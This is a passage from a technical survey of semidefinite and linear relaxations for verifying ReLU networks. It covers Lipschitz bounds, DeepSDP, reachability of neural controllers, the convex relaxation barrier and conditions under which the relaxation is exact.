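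*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic inequality without constant or linear terms that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. The description needs 2ⁿ conditions, one for each pattern of signs. Each condition requires a certain matrix M to be copositive, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every v with nonnegative entries. Even the complete set cannot distinguish max(0, x) from its mirror image min(0, x), because a quadratic form has the same value at v and −v. DeepSDP avoids this ambiguity by including the constant 1 in v, which allows the linear constraint z ≥ 0.

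### A correction for Lipschitz bounds

The coupling is valid when both points come from the same pass through the network, but not in LipSDP, a related method that compares two passes.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. Write Δ for the change in a quantity between the two inputs. Each ReLU satisfies Δz_i(Δa_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0, and the S-procedure combines these constraints to prove that L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 0. The most accurate version of LipSDP also assumed that

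(Δz_i − Δz_j)((Δa_i − Δa_j) − (Δz_i − Δz_j)) ≥ 0.

Pauli and colleagues disproved this with a small example. The input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0, and the input of another rises from 0 to 1. Their outputs change by 0 and 1, so the left-hand side is (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. The paper's matrix expression is twice this, or −3. The paper prints −2, but only the sign matters. The assumption fails because the two units can move along parts of the curve with different slopes.

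Their second example shows how badly the bound can fail. The network computes tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − ½, which resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a Lipschitz constant close to 1. Any change in x changes the inputs of both hidden units by the same amount. The false constraint then forces their outputs to change by the same amount, which would make the network's output constant. LipSDP with coupling therefore gives an arbitrarily small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

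The remedy is to drop the coupling and use a diagonal matrix of multipliers, with one nonnegative multiplier per unit. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) notes the correction, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses diagonal multipliers to avoid the counterexamples. Pauli and colleagues also built the corrected condition into training. DeepSDP is unaffected because it couples units within a single pass.

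Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023) point out in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* that the corrected method's slope condition is the same for every function with slopes between 0 and 1, so it contains no information about which branch of the ReLU is in use. Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived further constraints that do hold for two passes through a ReLU layer, and these gave a tighter Lipschitz bound on a small test network.

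### How DeepSDP relates to the Shor relaxation

The Shor relaxation and DeepSDP start from the same quadratic constraints on a ReLU. The Shor relaxation optimizes over matrix entries, while DeepSDP optimizes over multipliers. Wang and colleagues describe the two as the primal and dual forms of the same relaxation, and Azuma and colleagues write out the primal program whose dual is DeepSDP.

The Lagrangian of the verification problem is

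L(v) = f(x) + vᵀM_in v + vᵀM_mid v.

DeepSDP's matrix inequality requires that L(v) − d is never positive, whatever values the hidden activations take. Minimising d over the multipliers is therefore the dual problem introduced earlier.

Let ⟨M, P⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries of M and P. If P is feasible for the Shor relaxation, then ⟨M_in, P⟩ and ⟨M_mid, P⟩ are nonnegative, because they are weighted sums of the relaxed constraints. Since P ⪰ 0 and M = M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0, the total ⟨M, P⟩ is at most zero. Hence ⟨M_out, P⟩ ≤ 0, so the relaxed value of f is at most d.

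Every bound d that DeepSDP certifies therefore holds for the relaxation as well as the network. The smallest such d equals the relaxed maximum if both programs have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. Azuma and colleagues use this duality to derive conditions under which DeepSDP is exact for networks with one hidden layer.

DeepSDP and the 2018 program still differ in which constraints they include. The 2018 program uses activation bounds to limit the squares of hidden activations. DeepSDP's ReLU constraints use the bounds only to identify stable units, although its framework also permits limits on the squares. DeepSDP includes the couplings, which the 2018 program lacks.

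Fazlyab and colleagues compared the two programs on random networks with ten inputs and one output. They fixed ε at 0.2 and averaged over 100 networks for each depth. They used a mixed-integer solver to find the exact maximum for the shallowest networks.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP bound | 2018 program's bound | DeepSDP time (s) | 2018 program's time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
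| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 8.26 | 4.71 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 34.18 | 31.20 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 78.95 | 94.74 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 164.63 | 207.77 |

DeepSDP's advantage over the 2018 bound grows from about 1% with one hidden layer to 18% with five. With two layers, it closes about a third of the gap between that bound and the true maximum. These networks had random weights, so the figures may not carry over to trained ones. Brown and colleagues found a similar ordering on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, where DeepSDP's bound was sometimes exact and the 2018 program's never was.

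### Enclosing the set of outputs

A robustness proof fixes the output condition in advance. DeepSDP can also treat the condition as unknown and find the smallest region that provably contains all the outputs.

For a polytope, the user chooses the direction c of each face, and one SDP per face finds the smallest d for which cᵀf(x) ≤ d holds over all permitted inputs. For an ellipsoid {y : ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ 1}, the unknowns are A and b, and the program minimises log det A⁻¹, which measures the volume. The matrix inequality contains products of the unknowns, but a standard rewriting, the Schur complement, turns it into a larger inequality that is linear in A and b.

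Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP's polytopes with those of the 2018 program on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and up to four hidden layers of 100 units. DeepSDP's polytopes fitted the true output sets more closely, and the difference was larger in deeper networks.

### Networks that control a system

The same enclosures can track a physical system whose controller is a neural network. Such controllers are often used because they are fast. Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every time step to choose the next action, and a network trained to imitate it can replace that computation with a single pass.

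Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, consider a system whose state x_t changes according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c,

where u_t is the network's output after clipping to the limits of the actuators. Two extra ReLU layers perform the clipping, so it needs no new theory. The next state is linear in the entries of v, which means that DeepSDP's matrix inequality can enclose the next state in the same way as it encloses a network's output. Reach-SDP then uses this enclosure as the input set for the following step, and so on. Any excess in one enclosure carries over into the next.

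The first of the two Reach-SDP examples is a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity, controlled through its acceleration. The controller had two hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. Initial positions lay between 2.5 and 3, and velocities between −0.25 and 0.25. Reach-SDP proved that every such state comes within 0.25 of the origin in both coordinates after six steps, without breaking the limits on position and speed. It enclosed the reachable states in polytopes with eight faces.

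The second example is a quadrotor with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its controller had two hidden layers of 32 units and imitated a nonlinear predictive controller. The enclosures were ellipsoids, because good face directions for a polytope are hard to find in higher dimensions. Reach-SDP proved that all states in a small initial ellipsoid reach a target box after ten steps of 0.1 seconds while respecting the constraints. Both examples use controllers far smaller than image classifiers. The method also requires linear dynamics, which the quadrotor has only because Hu and colleagues use the tangents of its pitch and roll angles as control inputs.

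A system that starts in an invariant set never leaves it, so such a set gives a guarantee for every future step, whereas a proof over ten steps covers only those ten. Fazlyab and colleagues looked for an invariant set in a system with two state variables and a controller with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They enclosed the states reachable in one step from a box around the origin and checked that the enclosure fit inside the same box. The largest box that passed extended 0.65 from the origin in each coordinate, while the system's limits were at 5. The small size may be due to loose bounds, the controller or the choice of a box as the shape.

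Later work simplifies this approach to make it faster or extends it to give stronger guarantees. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces Reach-SDP's semidefinite program with a linear one to handle larger problems. It also allows for uncertainty in the dynamics and tightens the result by dividing the initial set into parts.

To get guarantees over unlimited time, researchers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive away from the target state and decreases as the system runs. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) seeks such stability proofs using sums of squares, which generalise the two squares in the hand-worked certificate to polynomials of higher degree. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based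 Controllers* (2025) searches for a Lyapunov function together with an invariant set on which it is valid. The search solves a sequence of SDPs and needs a starting point. One option is to solve another SDP for a quadratic Lyapunov function of a linear approximation to the system near the target. This works only if the combined system is smooth near the target, so a ReLU controller with a kink there may need a different starting point.

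Quadratic constraints can also help design a controller for a system that contains a network. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) first rewrites the system exactly as a linear part connected to its nonlinear components, then replaces those components with quadratic constraints. Looseness remains a concern there too, and the planned ways to reduce it include pruning the network.

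## When is the semidefinite bound tighter than the linear one?

For a single unstable neuron, the triangle relaxation is always at least as tight as the semidefinite one. The semidefinite bound can still be tighter for a whole network, because the condition P ⪰ 0 jointly constrains units that the triangle relaxation treats separately. How much this helps depends on the weights, the input set and how the network was trained.

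### Two neurons that share their inputs

The small network from the first section already shows the effect. Its units are z₁ = max(0, a₁) and z₂ = max(0, a₂), where a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ are the weighted sums. The inputs now satisfy |x₁| ≤ ε and |x₂| ≤ ε, and the aim is to maximise z₁ + z₂.

The true maximum is 2ε. The total is 2x₁ if both units are active, and x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ if only one is. None of these can exceed 2ε, and the total equals 2ε when x₁ = ε.

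The linear bound is 3ε, the first section's result scaled by ε. Each triangle's upper edge is now z ≤ (a + 2ε)/2, and the point x₁ = ε, x₂ = 0, z₁ = z₂ = 1.5ε satisfies every linear constraint and attains the bound.

For the semidefinite bound, replace each number with a vector as before. The input constraints become ‖**x**₁‖ ≤ ε and ‖**x**₂‖ ≤ ε, and a unit with input vector **a** has a relaxed output of at most (**e**·**a** + ‖**a**‖)/2. Adding the limits for the two units gives

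z₁ + z₂ ≤ **e**·**x**₁ + ½(‖**x**₁ + **x**₂‖ + ‖**x**₁ − **x**₂‖).

By the parallelogram law, the squares of the two lengths on the right add up to 2‖**x**₁‖² + 2‖**x**₂‖², which is at most 4ε². The lengths therefore add up to at most 2√2 ε, and the total is at most (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. The relaxation attains this value when **x**₁ = ε**e** and **x**₂ is a vector of length ε perpendicular to **e**. Raghunathan and colleagues introduced this example and plotted the feasible sets to show that the semidefinite bound is smaller.

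The improvement comes entirely from constraining the two units jointly. Each weighted sum has a symmetric range, so the two relaxations agree on a single unit, and both allow an output of 1.5ε when a = ε. In the semidefinite program, that output requires ‖**a**‖ = 2ε. If both units had this output, the squared lengths would add up to 8ε², but the parallelogram law permits at most 4ε².

The same trade-off appears if we fix the inputs at x₁ = x₂ = ε/2. The linear relaxation allows z₁ = 1.5ε and z₂ = ε together. The semidefinite relaxation limits z₁ and z₂ jointly, so z₁ = 1.5ε forces z₂ = 0. The largest value of z₁ + z₂ is 2.5ε in the linear relaxation and 1.91ε in the semidefinite one, while the true value is ε.

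The shape of the input set matters too. If the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the true maximum is still 2ε. The linear bound is (1 + √2)ε, because each weighted sum now ranges from −√2 ε to √2 ε. The semidefinite program limits ‖**x**₁‖² + ‖**x**₂‖² to ε², so the two lengths in the formula above add up to at most 2ε and the bound is exactly 2ε. Chiu and colleagues describe a similar contrast at full scale: linear bound propagation is highly effective against ℓ∞ attacks but performs poorly against ℓ2 attacks. The hybrid method *SDP-CROWN* targets the ℓ2 case and avoids the √n loss from enclosing a ball in a box.

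### Random weights

Raghunathan and colleagues extended the example to a network with d inputs and one layer of m hidden units. Every weight is +1 or −1, chosen independently by a fair coin. The clean input is 0, ε is 1, there are no constants, and the objective is the sum of all the hidden units. They proved that

- the linear bound is always at least md/2;
- the semidefinite bound is at most γ(m√d + d√m) for some fixed number γ, with probability at least 1 − exp(−(m + d)).

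The ratio of the two therefore grows at least like the square root of the smaller of m and d.

Each weighted sum ranges from −d to d, so at x = 0 the linear (triangle) relaxation allows all m units to output d/2 at once.

For the semidefinite half, let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and let **a**_i = Σ_k W_ik **x**_k be the input vector of unit i. The argument has four steps:

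1. Since **e** has length one, **e**·**z**_i ≤ ‖**z**_i‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the objective is at most √m times the square root of Σ_i ‖**z**_i‖².
2. The ReLU equation ‖**z**_i‖² = **z**_i·**a**_i implies ‖**z**_i‖ ≤ ‖**a**_i‖.
3. Each coordinate of the vectors **a**_i is W applied to the same coordinate of the vectors **x**_k. Hence Σ_i ‖**a**_i‖² ≤ ‖W‖² Σ_k ‖**x**_k‖² ≤ ‖W‖² d, and the objective is at most √(md) ‖W‖.
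4. A standard result on random matrices says that ‖W‖ is at most a constant times √m + √d, with the probability stated above.

Step 3 generalises the parallelogram law. The semidefinite program limits the sum of the squared lengths of all the hidden units' input vectors, and the linear program has no such limit.

Two of the networks in the 2018 experiments have d = 784 and m = 500. At this size, the linear bound is at least 196,000. A random sign matrix of the same size has a norm close to √m + √d, or about 50, so the semidefinite bound is at most about 31,500.

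The paper also states that the semidefinite bound is at least of order m√d + d√m, but its proof covers only the upper limit. The lower limit follows from a short argument. If each input is +1 or −1 at random, a unit's average output is about 0.4√d, so some input gives a total of at least about 0.4m√d. Matching the sign of each input to the sign of the sum of its outgoing weights gives a total of about 0.8d√m, or 14,000 for the sizes above. The true maximum is therefore of the same order as the semidefinite bound, so the relaxation is correct to within a constant factor for these networks of any size.

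Trained networks differ from this model in ways that mostly favour the linear bound. In the theorem, every unit is unstable, with a range centred on zero, and has a positive weight in the objective. In a trained network, the margin gives some units negative weights. With one hidden layer, the linear relaxation is exact for those units at any given input, because maximizing the objective lowers z to max(0, a), the smallest value that satisfies z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. Many units are also stable when ε is small, and the triangle relaxation is exact for them too.

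When weights are correlated, the semidefinite bound may be no tighter than the linear one. If every weight is +1, then ‖W‖ = √(md), and both bounds equal md, which is also the true maximum. All the units reach their largest output at the same input, so treating them separately does not loosen the bound. The semidefinite program has an advantage when different units reach their largest outputs at different inputs. The theorem proves that the gap can be large, but finding its size on a particular trained network requires experiments.

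### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear methods have improved steadily, but Salman and colleagues showed that there is a limit to how tight a broad class of methods can get. The class includes any verifier that replaces each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over an interval of inputs, as CROWN and the other linear propagation methods of the time do. For a ReLU, the triangle gives the best possible pair of bounds, so no verifier in the class can be tighter than the linear program that uses a triangle for every unit, with activation bounds computed in the same way. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

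Salman and colleagues proved that applying Lagrange multipliers directly to the equations a = Wx + b and z = max(0, a) gives, at best, the triangle bound. The Lagrangian is then a sum of terms that each involve a single variable, so maximizing it splits into a separate problem for each unit. The semidefinite program is not limited to the triangle bound because its multipliers apply to z(z − a) = 0. In this constraint, a is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the Lagrangian contains products of different units and maximizing it no longer splits by unit.

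To measure the barrier, Salman and colleagues solved linear programs for the lower and upper limits of every hidden unit, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. One of their MNIST networks was adversarially trained and had two hidden layers of 100 units. At ε = 0.1, it misclassified 15.9% of the test images either before or after a PGD attack. The best linear relaxation could prove only that the robust error was at most 61.6%, compared with 71.3% for a fast greedy method. An exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit lowered this upper bound to 34.4%.

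The barrier mattered much less for a network of the same size trained to suit linear bounds. At the same radius, its true robust error was 14.5%, and the linear relaxation proved that it was at most 17.2%.

Semidefinite bounds have since gone well past the barrier on these same networks. Using a first-order solver that also handles larger convolutional networks, Dathathri and colleagues verified 79.2% of 500 test images on the adversarially trained network, which leaves an error of at most 20.8%. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2023) tested the networks against ℓ2 attacks. The table shows how many of 1,000 images each method proved robust, and the number that survived PGD is an upper limit. The semidefinite and linear columns use the same activation bounds, and the branch-and-bound tool α,β-CROWN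 had a limit of 300 seconds.

| Training | ℓ2 radius | Best linear relaxation | α,β-CROWN | Semidefinite | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 209 | 672 | 762 | 774 |
| For linear bounds | 1.0 | 411 | 641 | 730 | 755 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 37 | 124 | 381 | 485 |

The middle row suggests that training for linear bounds carries over poorly to a different input set. The training assumed ℓ∞ changes, but under ℓ2 changes the linear relaxation certified only slightly more than half of the images that survived the attack.

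A linear relaxation can also get past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses linear inequalities and still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it treats each neuron as a function of all its inputs instead of their weighted sum. In the two-neuron example over a box, this gives the inequalities z₁ ≤ ε + x₂ and z₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε, which is the exact answer and tighter than the semidefinite bound of 2.41ε.

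Getting past the single-neuron barrier does not guarantee exactness either. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that linear relaxations remain inexact even if they treat all the neurons of a layer jointly. In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed the units

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

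and four more ReLUs compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The smallest possible output is 1. Two of the inputs give (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). The point halfway between these is (1, 1), where the output would be 0, and no convex set can contain the two end points without containing it.

The theorem concerns linear constraints, but the basic semidefinite program fails on this example too. The average of the two inputs' rank-one matrices, with the last four units set to zero, satisfies all the program's constraints, so the program's lower bound on the output is also 0.

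### Adding the triangle inequalities

On some networks, the plain semidefinite program is looser than the linear one. It can be inexact even for stable units. For example, if a unit's input x lies between −4 and 0, its output is always zero, but the program allows an output of 0.5 at x = −1.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, by Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, compares the two relaxations on a network trained on MNIST without adversarial training, with two hidden layers of 64 units. At radii of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the plain semidefinite program verified fewer images than the triangle relaxation and took longer.

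Their remedy is to add the upper edge of each triangle to the semidefinite program. For an unstable unit j in a one-layer network, with limits l_j and u_j on its weighted sum, this is the constraint

P[z_j] ≤ u_j(Σ_k W_jk P[x_k] − l_j)/(u_j − l_j),

which is linear in the entries of P. For stable units, the corresponding constraint makes the output equal to zero or to the weighted sum.

The combined program is at least as tight as either relaxation. It has all the constraints of the plain semidefinite program, so its maximum cannot be larger. To compare it with the linear program, take any matrix P that it allows and read the values of the inputs and units from the first row. These values satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and the upper edge of the triangle. They also respect the input limits, because P ⪰ 0 and the input constraint together give

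P[x_k]² ≤ P[x_kx_k] ≤ (l_k + u_k)P[x_k] − l_k u_k,

where l_k and u_k are now the limits of input k, and this means that P[x_k] lies between them. The first row is therefore a feasible point of the linear program with the same objective value. Since this holds for every allowed P, the combined maximum is at most the linear one. The argument extends to several layers as long as both programs use the same activation bounds.

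The extra constraints do not always change the bound. In the two-neuron example, the semidefinite optimum has z₁ = z₂ = 1.21ε, which is already below the triangle's limit of 1.5ε, so the bound stays at 2.41ε.

### The 2018 MNIST comparison

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the plain semidefinite program on three MNIST networks, none of which had been trained for this relaxation. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 units, one trained with the researchers' earlier gradient certificate and the other with a linear relaxation. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was adversarially trained against PGD. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test images that each method failed to certify at ε = 0.1, along with the error under PGD, which is a lower limit on that share.

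| | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD error | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient certificate | 35% | 93% | – |

The semidefinite program left the fewest images uncertified on all three networks. On the first two, it also improved on the certificate each network was trained with. On the gradient-trained network, it did better than a concurrent mixed-integer method by Tjeng and Tedrake, which certified an error of at most 30%. But the semidefinite program was slower, taking about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the linear one.

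The gradient certificate does not apply to the third network. It bounds the gradient over the whole input space, so it is loose for a network whose gradient is small only near realistic images.

The linear certificate fails because of unstable units, which switch between active and inactive within the permitted set. For an unstable unit with limits l and u, the triangle's upper edge exceeds the correct output by up to −lu/(u − l), when the weighted sum is zero. In a network with one hidden layer, the linear program lets every unstable unit with a positive weight in the margin add its overshoot at the same time. About 100 of the 500 units switch in the LP-trained network and 375 in the gradient-trained one, based on the rates in the first section. In the semidefinite program, the overshoots depend on the lengths of the vectors **a**_i, which are jointly limited, so the total overshoot grows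 more slowly.

Later tests were more favorable to the linear method. Dathathri and colleagues reran the three networks on 500 images, using CROWN instead of interval arithmetic to compute activation bounds. The linear relaxation verified 79.4% of images on the LP-trained network, 39.5% on the gradient-trained network and 26.6% on the adversarially trained one. The semidefinite relaxation verified 80.2%, 85.2% and 91.0%, respectively.

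Better activation bounds probably explain much of the change for the adversarially trained network, but they cannot explain it for the gradient-trained one, because interval arithmetic is already exact for the first hidden layer's weighted sums. Something else in the set-up must have differed, perhaps the permitted inputs, since restricting pixels to valid brightness values would shrink the box. Batten and colleagues found a similar 35% for the linear relaxation on the gradient-trained network, so the 97% failure rate from 2018 overstates that relaxation's weakness. A wide gap between the semidefinite and linear bounds remains in all three experiments on the two networks that were not trained for linear bounds.

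## When is the relaxation exact, and why does it loosen with depth?

A relaxation is exact, or tight, if its relaxation gap is zero. In that case, let v be the vector containing the constant 1, a worst-case input and all the activations it produces. The matrix P = vvᵀ satisfies every constraint and attains the bound, so an exact relaxation always has an optimal matrix of rank one. A solver that finds such a matrix gives both the bound and an input that attains it.

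Even when a rank-one optimal matrix exists, the solver may not find it. If two inputs tie for the worst case, the average of their matrices is also optimal and has rank two, and interior-point solvers converge to an optimal matrix of the highest possible rank. Zhang therefore calls the relaxation tight only if it has a unique optimal matrix and that matrix has rank one. Brown and colleagues use a looser definition. They give an example in which the optimal matrix has a higher rank but the bound is still exact, and they recover the worst-case inputs by splitting the matrix into rank-one parts, though such a split does not always exist.

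For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2021) derives a condition that every rank-one solution must satisfy. From this condition, the paper defines the rank-1 gap, a nonnegative number that is zero for a rank-one matrix.

### Collinearity as the test

Geometrically, the relaxation replaces every number in the network with a vector, and P has rank one exactly when all these vectors lie on the line through the unit vector **e**. Zhang proved that the relaxation has a unique solution of rank one if and only if the vectors in every optimal solution lie on this line.

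We only need to check that the vectors of the network's inputs are collinear with **e**, because collinearity then passes from each layer to the next. Suppose the weighted sum entering a ReLU has the vector a**e**. The ReLU equation then becomes ‖**z**‖² = a(**e**·**z**). If a is negative, the right-hand side cannot be positive, because **e**·**z** ≥ 0, so **z** = 0. If a ≥ 0, the constraint **e**·**z** ≥ a gives ‖**z**‖² ≤ (**e**·**z**)². A vector cannot be shorter than its coordinate along **e**, so **z** lies along **e**.

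### Projecting onto a hyperbola

Zhang analysed the problem of finding the smallest change to the clean input x̄ that brings the last hidden layer within a distance ρ of a chosen target t. The usual attack problem instead fixes the perturbation radius and maximises the margin. Zhang's version is the least-squares restriction of that problem, because it replaces the linear condition for misclassification with a ball around t. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest change, so a smaller value is a looser bound.

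For a single neuron, the problem is to minimise |x − x̄| subject to |max(0, x) − t| ≤ ρ. Take 0 < ρ < t and x̄ < t − ρ, so that the attacker has to move. The answer is x = t − ρ. The relaxation works with vectors **x** and **z** instead, and Zhang solved it in three steps:

1. Fix **x** and find the possible output **z** closest to t**e**. The outputs form a spherical cap with centre **x**/2 and radius ‖**x**‖/2. If t**e** lies above the cap, its distance from the cap is ‖t**e** − **x**/2‖ − ‖**x**‖/2.
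2. Require this distance to be at most ρ. Multiplying by two gives ‖2t**e** − **x**‖ − ‖**x**‖ ≤ 2ρ, which compares the distances from **x** to two fixed points, 2t**e** and the origin. The boundary of this region is one branch of a hyperbola with those points as foci. Its major axis is the line through **e**, and its vertex is (t − ρ)**e**, the true answer.
3. Find the point of the region closest to x̄**e**. This is a projection onto the hyperbola, and the relaxation is exact if and only if the projection lies on the major axis.

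The branch curves around x̄**e**. If x̄**e** is close to the vertex, the vertex is the nearest point. If it is further away than the curve's radius of curvature there, which is (t² − ρ²)/ρ, two points on the sides of the curve are nearer. Zhang's condition for exactness is accordingly

t − x̄ < t²/ρ.

With t = 1 and x̄ = −1, this holds for ρ below ½. The relaxation is also exact for ρ ≥ 1, because the clean input already meets the target and the distance is zero. In between, it is loose. At ρ = 0.8, for example, the true distance is 1.2, but the relaxation gives 1.04.

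### One hidden layer

With a whole layer of units, the weighted sum of each unit has its own hyperbola, and the input vectors have to satisfy all of them together. Zhang found a sufficient condition for the solution to stay on the axis. Let W be the weight matrix, t_min the smallest entry of the target, and

κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞,

where ‖·‖_∞ of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The relaxation is exact if ρ < t_min/(2(1 + κ)) and every entry of Wx̄ − t has absolute value below t_min²/(2ρκ).

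These assumptions are strong. WWᵀ has to be invertible, so the layer cannot have more units than inputs. Every unit also has to be active at the target. Since κ is at least 1, ρ has to be less than a quarter of the smallest target activation, which keeps every unit active at every output the attacker may aim for. The network is linear over that region, so the original problem is already convex. The theorem shows that the relaxation is exact on these easy instances.

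In Zhang's experiments, the relaxation was often exact even where the theorem did not apply. One test network had 50 units in its first layer and only 49 inputs, so WWᵀ could not be invertible. For each of 1,000 pairs of images, Zhang used one as the clean image and the hidden activations of the other as the target, and tested a range of ρ. The relaxation was generally exact for one layer, and loose cases were most common at intermediate values of ρ, as with a single neuron.

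### How a second layer breaks the argument

Zhang's example of a deeper network is max(0, max(0, x)), which equals max(0, x), so the true answer does not change. But the relaxation has an extra vector **z** between the two ReLUs. With one ReLU, **z** had to lie in a ball of radius ρ around t**e**. Here, steps 1 and 2 apply to the outer ReLU, so **z** only has to satisfy the hyperbola condition.

Suppose x̄ is negative and **z** makes an angle θ with **e**. The nearest input vector that can produce **z** is then at a distance of

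‖**z**‖ + |x̄| cos θ

from x̄**e**. Tilting **z** away from the axis lowers the second term. In the ball, it also quickly raises the smallest possible ‖**z**‖, which discourages tilting. Along the hyperbola, ‖**z**‖ grows much more slowly, so a tilted vector often wins. Working this out gives the range of starting points for which each relaxation is exact:

- with one ReLU, |x̄| < t(t − ρ)/ρ;
- with two ReLUs, |x̄| < t(t − ρ)/(t + ρ).

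For t = 1 and x̄ = −1, the two-ReLU relaxation is not exact for any ρ between 0 and 1:

| ρ | True distance | Bound with one ReLU | Bound with two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.45 |

The same thing happens when the aim is to maximise an output. A ReLU's output vector lies on the sphere that has its input vector as a diameter, so turning the vector towards **e** by an angle θ multiplies its length by cos θ. If an input bounded between −1 and 1 is fixed at x = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows an input vector of length 1 perpendicular to **e**. One ReLU can turn this vector by 45° and reach a height of 0.50. Two ReLUs can turn it by 30° each and reach 0.65, and three can reach 0.73. Several small turns lose less length than one large turn, so the height approaches 1 as the chain grows, even though the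 extra ReLUs do nothing in the real network. Activation bounds reduce the effect but don't remove it. Adding 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 for the middle unit of the two-ReLU chain lowers the height from 0.65 to 0.60.

In Zhang's experiments on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the optimal matrix had rank one in 100% of cases when the problem included only the first layer, and in 0% when it included two or more. A matrix counted as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the next. The network was too large for a standard solver, so Zhang used a local search. In Zhang's experience, this search found a rank-one solution whenever the relaxation was tight, but it is not guaranteed to.

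These rates count exact cases and do not measure the size of the gap. On the random networks of Fazlyab and colleagues, the 2018 program's gap grew from about 6% of the true maximum with one hidden layer to 34% with two.

### Collinearity applied to DeepSDP

In a 2025 paper, Azuma and colleagues applied the collinearity test to the primal form of DeepSDP, the robust-control version of the relaxation. They required only that some optimal solution be collinear, since this is enough to make the bound exact. They considered networks with one hidden layer and linear output conditions, and left out the constraints that couple pairs of neurons. The paper has three theorems and no experiments.

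Azuma and colleagues proved that DeepSDP is exact for a single neuron max(0, x + b) if the midpoint x̄ of its input interval satisfies x̄ ≥ −b. They reversed Zhang's order, first finding the best input vector for each output vector **z**. When x̄ ≥ −b, this input is **z** − b**e**, so the possible outputs lie in a ball centred on the axis, and the highest point of that ball is also on the axis. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the weighted sum lies between l and u, the condition requires l ≥ −u, but the maximum is exact down to l = −3u.

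Another theorem extends this to a box of inputs when the weight matrix is the identity, so that each neuron has its own input. The theorem's statement omits the earlier condition x̄ ≥ −b, but the proof relies on it. Without this condition, the result fails even for one neuron. With b = 0 and inputs between −10 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the relaxation gives 1.68.

The broadest theorem, that DeepSDP is exact for any weights if the inputs form a ball or an ellipsoid, is false as stated. A counterexample has two inputs with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 and three ReLUs without bias terms, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. The largest possible sum of the three outputs is 1. In the relaxation, **x**₁ and **x**₂ can be perpendicular to **e** and to each other, each with length 1/√2. The input vector of every ReLU then also has length 1/√2 and is perpendicular to **e**, so each output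 can reach half that length. The total is 3/(2√2), or about 1.06, which exceeds the true maximum.

The proof expresses the best input vectors as combinations of **e** and the output vectors. It then replaces each output vector with its component along **e** but keeps the coefficients fixed, which is an error because the coefficients depend on the output vectors.

### Trained classifiers and the linear margin

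None of these theorems guarantees exactness for the usual robustness problem on a trained classifier. Zhang recovers the linear margin condition by letting ρ go to infinity and moving the target away at the same rate, so that the ball becomes a half-space. In this limit, no entry of the target is larger than about ρ, so the one-layer theorem doesn't apply, because it needs every entry to exceed 2(1 + κ)ρ. Zhang reports that the relaxation of the linear version is often loose in practice. On a one-layer network with 50 units, the least-squares approximation to the linear version was loose for ρ between 0.4 and 60, though the recovered input still fooled the classifier.

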